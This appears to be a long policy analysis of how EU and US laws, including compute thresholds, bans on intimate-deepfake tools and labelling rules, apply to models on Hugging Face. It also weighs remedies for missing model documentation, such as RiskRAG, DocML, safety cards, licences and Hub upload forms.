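No licence exempts a model that poses "systemic risk", as the European Commission's *Recital 104* confirms. The Act presumes that models trained with the most compute pose this risk.

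### A worked example of the thresholds

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. This is hard to measure, so the Commission uses the amount of computing as a rough test. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Specialised models, such as those that only transcribe speech or enlarge pictures, don't count.

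For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and, during training, about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

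A hobbyist then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| The hobbyist's fine-tune | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| **EU threshold for general-purpose models** | 10²³ |
| The company's model | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| **EU threshold for systemic risk** | 10²⁵ |
| **California's threshold for frontier models** | 10²⁶ |

The company's model is above the EU's lowest compute threshold, so the company must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, even if the release is open source. The model would need about 14 times as much training compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and about 139 times as much to reach California's threshold.

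If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its provider must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold.

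Outsiders often can't do this calculation because they don't know the number of training tokens. A model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, would reach 10²⁵ operations if trained on about 62 trillion tokens, but Qwen's card doesn't describe the training data. The legal total can also include computing that the formula leaves out, such as generating synthetic training data.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm. Stable Diffusion was used to make many of the first convincing sexual deepfakes. Its original model card listed 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is about 7 × 10²² operations, below even the EU's lowest threshold. Its provider might therefore have had no duties under Article 53, although the Commission can still treat a smaller model as general-purpose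 if it is versatile enough.

### Modified models

People who modify a model rarely become providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the model in the example, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. The hobbyist's fine-tune takes 1/50,000 of that amount.

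WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if nobody outside the company knows how much computing the original model took, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower limit is about 7,000 times what the hobbyist used.

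Anyone who passes the limit has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case they take on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

This rule excludes nearly all the fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies on the Hub, whatever their licence. Many original models are also too small or too specialised to count. The open-source exemption probably explains only a small part of why the Act doesn't require documentation for most models on the Hub, though it gets most of the attention in debates about the Act.

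The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can also demand documents, test a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Anyone can complain to the Office about a suspected breach, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Companies that build on a model can report a provider's inadequate documentation through a separate channel.

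The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects providers to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents some of these providers in the EU.

By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging it in an open letter to follow up with evaluations, market removals and fines where necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, including claims about computing.

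Checking many small developers would be far harder. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit had to check every model on the Hub with more than 100 downloads, each person would have about 2,700 to check.

### US state laws for the largest developers

Three states have passed similar laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful ones.

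| Law | In force from | Main targets | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
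| Illinois's SB 315 | start of 2027 | large frontier developers | similar to the others, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates and reporting deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits. New York has opened registration for developers, who face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

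SB 53 also has two tiers. Its strictest requirements, including the safety framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report on the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. Developers can put this information in a model card, so the law nearly makes cards compulsory for a handful of models.

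Hardly anyone on the Hub trains models at this scale. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example would need 139 times as much computing to reach it, and a volunteer who compresses or fine-tunes that model would be even further below it. These laws could improve the documentation for very large open releases, but they do nothing about the millions of models that have no card.

### Tools that make abusive images

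Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban comes from the Digital Omnibus and is listed ninth in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It covers video and audio as well as pictures, and has no compute threshold. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned practices.

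The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has marked up to show the changes, forbids putting such a system on the market in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make this material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get this material from the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

A website that advertises fake nudes clearly falls under the first. A photo editor that undresses anyone on request, with no filter, falls under the second. An image generator is probably legal if its developer kept sexual images out of the training data and users would have to retrain it to produce them.

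Stable Diffusion is a harder case because users could turn off its filter without any retraining. If turning off a filter isn't a "significant technical modification", a developer who relies on one may be breaking the law. The lawmakers' explanatory notes, on EUR-Lex, list filters, data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. The lawmakers also accept that what a developer can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example.

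Three features of the Act could limit the ban's effect on the Hub:

- It applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A web app is clearly a system, but a file of weights with no interface may not be.
- Putting something on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A hobbyist who shares a deepfake adapter may not meet that definition.
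- The ban on using such systems doesn't cover private individuals acting for personal reasons. Victims would have to rely on criminal law.

Campaigners disagree about the ban. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit, strongly supported it because existing EU law mainly deals with how abusive images spread rather than the tools that make them. But it warned that a badly drafted ban could restrict open-source AI too much. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* that the harm is real but says lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong process, as part of a package that weakened the Act overall.

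Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes that Britain has also taken steps to ban nudify apps. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Unlike the EU's rules for providers, a possession offence can apply to someone who keeps such a model on a home computer.

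The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers the images themselves, so it doesn't require anyone to take down a model that can make them.

### Labels on synthetic media

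The EU has also required labels on AI-generated media since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a form that software can detect, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Businesses and organisations that publish deepfakes must also tell the audience that the content is artificial. Gao reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, and that the maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

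Open-source systems aren't exempt from these rules either, but the marks are harder to keep in place when users have the weights. If a separate program adds the mark, users can leave it out, as they can a safety filter. Developers can train some kinds of watermark into the model itself, but further training may weaken them. So the rules will probably work better on honest businesses and online services than on people who want to deceive.

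More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, but fraudsters who clone voices at home have no reason to follow it.

### What must hosts do?

Hosts have fewer duties than developers. Storing a model's files doesn't by itself make Hugging Face the model's provider under the AI Act. Its main EU duties come from the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. A host must let people report illegal content, and it can be liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. The law doesn't require hosts to check every upload in advance.

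Critics say this leaves a gap. For *Unmoderated by Design*, the European non-profit AI Forensics (2026) investigated Spaces, the small applications that people run on Hugging Face's site. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in an image in response to a simple prompt, and only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of moderation.

The group also set up its own Spaces to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of the total) sought to undress or sexualise a person. People who use an unfiltered image editor may not be typical of the site's users, but the results show that some users are looking for tools that do this.

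The Next Web's argument that a ban on apps would miss tools like these, because they are hosted on Hugging Face, is only partly right. A Space has an interface, so it is probably an AI system in its own right, and the ban could apply to its creator. But the creator may be anonymous, outside the EU or not acting commercially, and the ban doesn't name the host as responsible.

If the ban makes a particular Space illegal, Hugging Face could still have a duty under the Digital Services Act to remove it once someone reports it. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that in July the European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both laws. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face in a letter dated 30 July what, if anything, it was doing to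 prevent the exploitation of women and children (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), though the letter doesn't create any legal duty.

California has gone further by writing a rule specifically for sites that host models. AB 853, as enacted in October 2025, covers sites that let Californians download the weights or code of generative AI systems. From 1 January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required hidden labels in its output. An earlier California law requires those labels for image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users.

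Documentation matters here because the rule covers only hosts that act "knowingly." If a model's card doesn't mention labels, the host may not know whether the model adds them, and a host that never asks may face less legal risk than one that does. The rule also concerns only labels, so a site could comply while offering thousands of models with no documentation of their risks.

### Should small developers have to document their models?

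Supporters of wider duties point out that current laws leave out most of the models people can download. Chae and colleagues say that the risk disclosure rules in the EU and California apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. They call for basic disclosure regardless of a model's popularity or developer. They argue that the market won't provide it, because even among the most popular models, documentation depends on each company's habits, not on how many people use the model.

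Opponents of regulation worry about the burden on volunteers. In one large sample, individuals made almost 90% of the deployable models. Chakraborti and colleagues don't oppose regulation, but they warn that thorough evaluation takes money and expertise, and may be unrealistic for small teams whose members come and go. They also note that developers may fear losing users if they have to list their models' faults. After a long debate about how regulation would affect innovation, the EU largely exempted open-source developers from strict rules, though it encourages them to write model cards.

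The time needed to comply would depend on what the law required. Liang and colleagues took about 40 minutes per card to add cards to 42 models. At that rate, documenting the roughly 2.9 million models that lack an account of their risks would take more than 1,000 years of full-time work. Documenting only the 88,000 or so with more than 100 downloads would take about 33 years, shared among thousands of developers. These figures cover only the writing, not any safety tests.

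There is also good evidence that a general duty would produce boilerplate. In July 2024, more than four fifths of the risk sections on the Hub contained only Hugging Face's template text. Many developers who leave a voluntary section blank would probably fill a compulsory one with a generic, uninformative sentence.

This objection applies more to asking for a discussion of risks than to asking for facts. A developer, even a volunteer, can state in a few minutes which model they started from, what data they added and whether they ran any safety tests. "No safety tests" is a useful answer, and it leaves less room for evasion than a vague warning.

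A duty to document every upload is therefore hard to justify. It would cover thousands of practice projects that nobody uses and that regulators could not realistically check. The case for requiring documentation is stronger for models that many people download or that can make realistic images or voices of real people, but compute thresholds are a bad way to identify either group. Even a well-designed rule would mostly improve the behaviour of developers who are willing to identify themselves, because someone who uploads an abusive model from an anonymous account can ignore a documentation duty as easily as a ban.

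## What would get more models documented?

Asking uploaders a few factual questions and showing readers when a model card is blank would probably get more models documented than asking everyone to write about risks. Small studies suggest that a well-organised risk report helps people think through their choice of model. But nobody has shown that any remedy makes developers on the Hub document more models.

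### Software that drafts a risk section

Many developers struggle to think of risks, so a tool could suggest some. RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues built, drafts a report from what other people have written about similar models. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes from the results. The process has five steps:

1. The software compares the new model's description with 2,672 model cards and 649 AI incidents, and picks the ten closest matches from each collection.
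2. GPT-4o extracts the risks and adapts them. For example, a warning about cultures that don't use English becomes one about cultures that don't use Chinese if the new model learned from Chinese text.
3. A second tool suggests four likely uses of the model, and RiskRAG links each risk to the uses it affects.
4. RiskRAG takes precautions from the similar cards and matches them to the risks.
5. It puts first the risks that affect the most uses or have already caused harm.

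An earlier tool, CardGen, drew on a model's research paper and code, which many models on the Hub don't have. RiskRAG needs only a description of the model, but a developer with no card would have to write that description first.

The team tested RiskRAG on 215 popular model cards by giving it the descriptions without the risk sections. It found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The team read the results for the ten most popular models and found that most of the extra suggestions were relevant risks that the developers had left out. Others were repeats or applied to a different model. For example, RiskRAG listed creating false images as a risk for a model that could only read images. Developers therefore need to check the draft before publishing it.

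### Do people make better use of RiskRAG's reports?

In the first user study, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an original model card. Their task was to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). They did not rate it significantly higher for relevance to the task, although linking risks to uses was one of the tool's main aims. Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG.

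In the second study, 115 participants chose between two models for a media company. One pair of models described photographs and the other transcribed speech. Participants chose first from short descriptions, then again after reading about a past incident and either a RiskRAG report or the original card's risk sections. Every participant saw both formats. Three of the paper's authors then scored the participants' written explanations.

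| Group | Participants | Preferred RiskRAG | Named significantly more risks | Suggested significantly more precautions | Gave significantly better arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 38 | 58% | yes | yes | yes |
| Designers | 40 | 63% | yes | no | yes |
| Media professionals | 37 | 70% | no | no | no |

Only 22 of the 38 developers (58%) had this preference, which could easily be due to chance. Rao and colleagues also conclude that RiskRAG made participants more cautious, but developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices with both kinds of report, and the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG.

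The original cards had fuller risk sections than most, so RiskRAG might have a bigger advantage over a typical card. But the participants only read reports, so the studies can't show whether the tool would lead developers to write more of them, and developers who leave out the risk section today might not use the tool either.

### Prompting developers while they write

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of DocML, a tool that guides developers while they write model cards. DocML adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which many developers write and run code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one and links to good examples. If the developer exports a card with empty sections, DocML points them out.

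The team gave 16 people an incomplete card and about 40 minutes to choose a model, build another and update the documentation. Three of the eight people who used DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of data on race, while none of the other eight did. This is weak evidence, because even if DocML made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in its group.

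DocML didn't help participants find mistakes. A prompt can flag a missing section but not an error in an existing one. The card contained three deliberate errors, and the eight people with DocML made nine corrections in total, compared with ten for the others.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lab is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. DocML reaches only people who develop models in a notebook like JupyterLab. A volunteer who compresses someone else's model with a ready-made script would never see its panel.

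### Automatic bills of materials

An AI bill of materials puts what a developer has already published into a format that software can search, but it doesn't require developers to publish more.

If researchers find abusive images in a public dataset, a company that runs many models could search its bills of materials to see which of its models were trained on that dataset. But the search would miss every model whose developer hadn't named its training data, which was the case for most of the models that Erfan and colleagues studied.

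Completeness scores are also a poor guide to whether a developer has described any risks. Even the least complete record in that study scored 46.6 out of 100, partly because the software can automatically fill in fields such as the serial number.

Other tools record facts as they happen. AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues describe, logs the datasets and software used during training and signs the log so that others can detect later changes. If developers agreed to use it, this could provide good evidence of what went into a model, though it would not cover what people might do with the model.

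### A safety card backed by a licence

Chae and colleagues want three documents to work together: a safety card to inform people, an acceptable use policy to say what they may not do, and a licence to make the policy enforceable. Besides test results, the safety card covers:

- **Lineage:** the base model, and any other models whose output helped to train this one. A model can pick up another's habits from the text it wrote, even if the two share no weights.
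- **Safety training:** which methods the developer used, and whether people or another AI model judged the answers.
- **Gaps:** known failures, and anything that nobody has tested.

Many entries are boxes with options such as "no", "unknown" or "not tested", so a developer can answer honestly without running expensive tests.

But the template is long, and a volunteer who compresses a model is unlikely to know how the original developer trained it to refuse requests. The template is also designed mainly for language models. It has one box for multimodal safety, in a list of things that may not have been tested, and no question about whether the model can imitate a real person's face or voice. Image and voice generators would need extra questions. Chae and colleagues report no trial of the template with developers.

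### Do permissive licences undercut use policies?

Of the 500 most-downloaded models, 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences leave no room for a use policy. Apache 2.0 gives everyone a permanent right to use, change and share the work, and its full list of conditions for passing it on doesn't include a ban on impersonation. Someone who used an Apache-licensed model to impersonate people could therefore argue that the licence permitted this, whatever the developer's website said. American courts have also generally been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link.

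The team mistakenly cites Section 9 of Apache 2.0, which is about warranties, as showing that users don't have to accept the licence. The main argument doesn't depend on this supporting detail.

The team's revised version of Apache 2.0 attaches Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and lets the developer end the licence after a serious breach. It also requires anyone who shares a modified model to state in a model card that they changed it. That clause would directly produce a little documentation.

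There is a good case for keeping licences unrestricted. The Open Source Initiative doesn't allow licences to exclude fields of use, so people can build on a work without checking whether its maker approves of their purpose. Use policies also differ between models. DeepSeek's restricts military use, for example, while Stable Diffusion's restricts some medical and legal uses. A person who merges several models might have to follow several sets of rules, each written by a private company without consulting anyone.

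Restrictions may also burden honest users while doing little to stop abuse, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because they may not count as the work of a human author. Chae and colleagues raise this as a problem for standard licences, and their own licence refers to other rights as well as copyright. But it could face the same difficulty if someone gets the weights from a third party and never agrees to any terms.

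Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules would reduce uncertainty for researchers, and that a policy can influence behaviour even if nobody sues. This is plausible for companies that care about their reputation. But better documentation doesn't require restrictions on use. Apache 2.0 already requires people who share a work to pass on its attribution notices, and a similar condition could cover safety warnings.

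### What the Hub could do

Hugging Face has mostly relied on encouragement. In 2022 it labelled every README file as a model card and offered guidance on writing one, but it didn't check the contents, and risk sections are still optional. Bhat and colleagues read 50 popular cards on the site that year and found only one that discussed ethics or bias. On average, the cards contained about as much information as the documentation of GitHub projects that didn't mention model cards.

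The Hub could instead require answers to a few factual questions:

- Which model did you start from?
- What data did you add?
- Can the model produce realistic images, video or speech of real people?
- Did you test its safety, and where are the results?

The Hub could wait until a model passed 100 downloads before asking for documentation, which would spare people who upload practice projects and exempt about 97% of models. The question about real people should come at upload, because a deepfake model can do harm with very few downloads. If an uploader didn't answer, the site could leave the model out of search results without deleting it. Hugging Face may be reluctant to ask, though, since the answers could reveal problems it would then have to deal with.

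Flagging placeholder text would be easier. The template's wording is known, so software could replace an untouched section with the message "The uploader has provided no risk information". In July 2024, this message would have replaced most of the sections that appeared to cover risks. Readers would see at once that the information was missing, though the message wouldn't supply it.

The site could also show a base model's warnings on the pages of its derivatives. For the horror-story model that a hobbyist made from a volunteer's compressed copy, the page might say:

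> The uploader reports no safety tests. The developer of the original model warns that it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Two people have since modified the model, so its behaviour may be different.

This would work only where uploaders name the base model, and many don't. Some base models, including Qwen3.8-27B, have no section on risks to pass on. The site should also show only warnings, because a reassurance about the base model may be false for an "uncensored" copy. Chae and colleagues suggest signed, machine-readable cards that could carry this information from one model to the next.

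They also suggest giving well-documented models badges or more prominent positions. This would give developers a reason to write cards, but if the Hub ranked models by the length of their cards, developers could move up by adding filler. The experiment in which researchers wrote cards for 42 models doesn't settle whether ranking would help, because it measured how better cards affected downloads, not whether developers write better cards when they expect more downloads.

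### Who will own the Hub?

Nvidia will make these decisions if its purchase of Hugging Face goes ahead. 方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that about $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping staff. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would give it control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department is also looking at Nvidia's other acquisitions and its sales practices, according to 华尔街见闻. By 29 October, the department had not announced a legal challenge or a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review.

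Nvidia could keep its promise of an open platform without changing anything about model cards.

The Hub's ownership would matter most in ranking models. Nvidia publishes its own models there, and a large company can document a model more easily than a volunteer can, so a rule that favoured well-documented models could also favour the site's owner. Outsiders could check for this more easily if the Hub published its ranking criteria and based them on simple facts.

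### Would requirements just produce more copied text?

Some compulsory documentation would be vague, because a developer who has never tested a model can't write a specific warning about it. Chae and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, which found that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that the readers of model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers, but this expertise can't make up for information the developer doesn't have.

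The remedies differ in how much copying they would encourage:

| Remedy | Likely amount of copied text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory section on risks | high | a generic warning would satisfy the rule |
| Higher ranking for longer cards | high | filler would bring more visibility |
| RiskRAG | fairly high | developers could publish drafts based on other cards without reading them |
| DocML | moderate | it checks only whether a section is empty |
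| Long safety card | moderate | tick boxes leave less room for copying, but people may guess |
| AI bill of materials | low | it adds no new prose |
| Short factual questions | low | "none" is a useful answer |
| Warnings from the base model | high, but labelled | readers can see who wrote the warning and about which model |
| Flags on placeholder text | none | they expose text that nobody has filled in |

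Unchecked drafts from RiskRAG could be worse than the blank template, because readers can recognise a template but may trust a fluent list of risks. If developers published many such drafts, RiskRAG would also begin to retrieve them when it searched for similar cards. An AI agent that uploads models could fill in a compulsory essay just as easily. It would be better at answering factual questions, since it should be able to identify the model it started from and the data it added.

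Short questions and placeholder flags are the best response to the objection. Developers could still lie, for instance by claiming to have run safety tests, but the Hub could ask for a link to the results and check a sample of them. None of these measures would produce a detailed account of risks, because someone has to test the model to write one.

Hugging Face could find out what works by showing different upload forms to randomly chosen accounts. Suppose that 1.3% of new models now have a real account of risks (*p*₁), and a new form doubles the share to 2.6% (*p*₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the number of models needed in each group is about:

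*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 1,770

The Hub grew by about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026, so about two days of uploads would be enough for both groups. The trial would need to run somewhat longer, because one account can upload hundreds of nearly identical models. People would also have to read the cards, because a keyword search would count pasted warnings as a success, and they would have to do so without knowing which form each uploader had seen.
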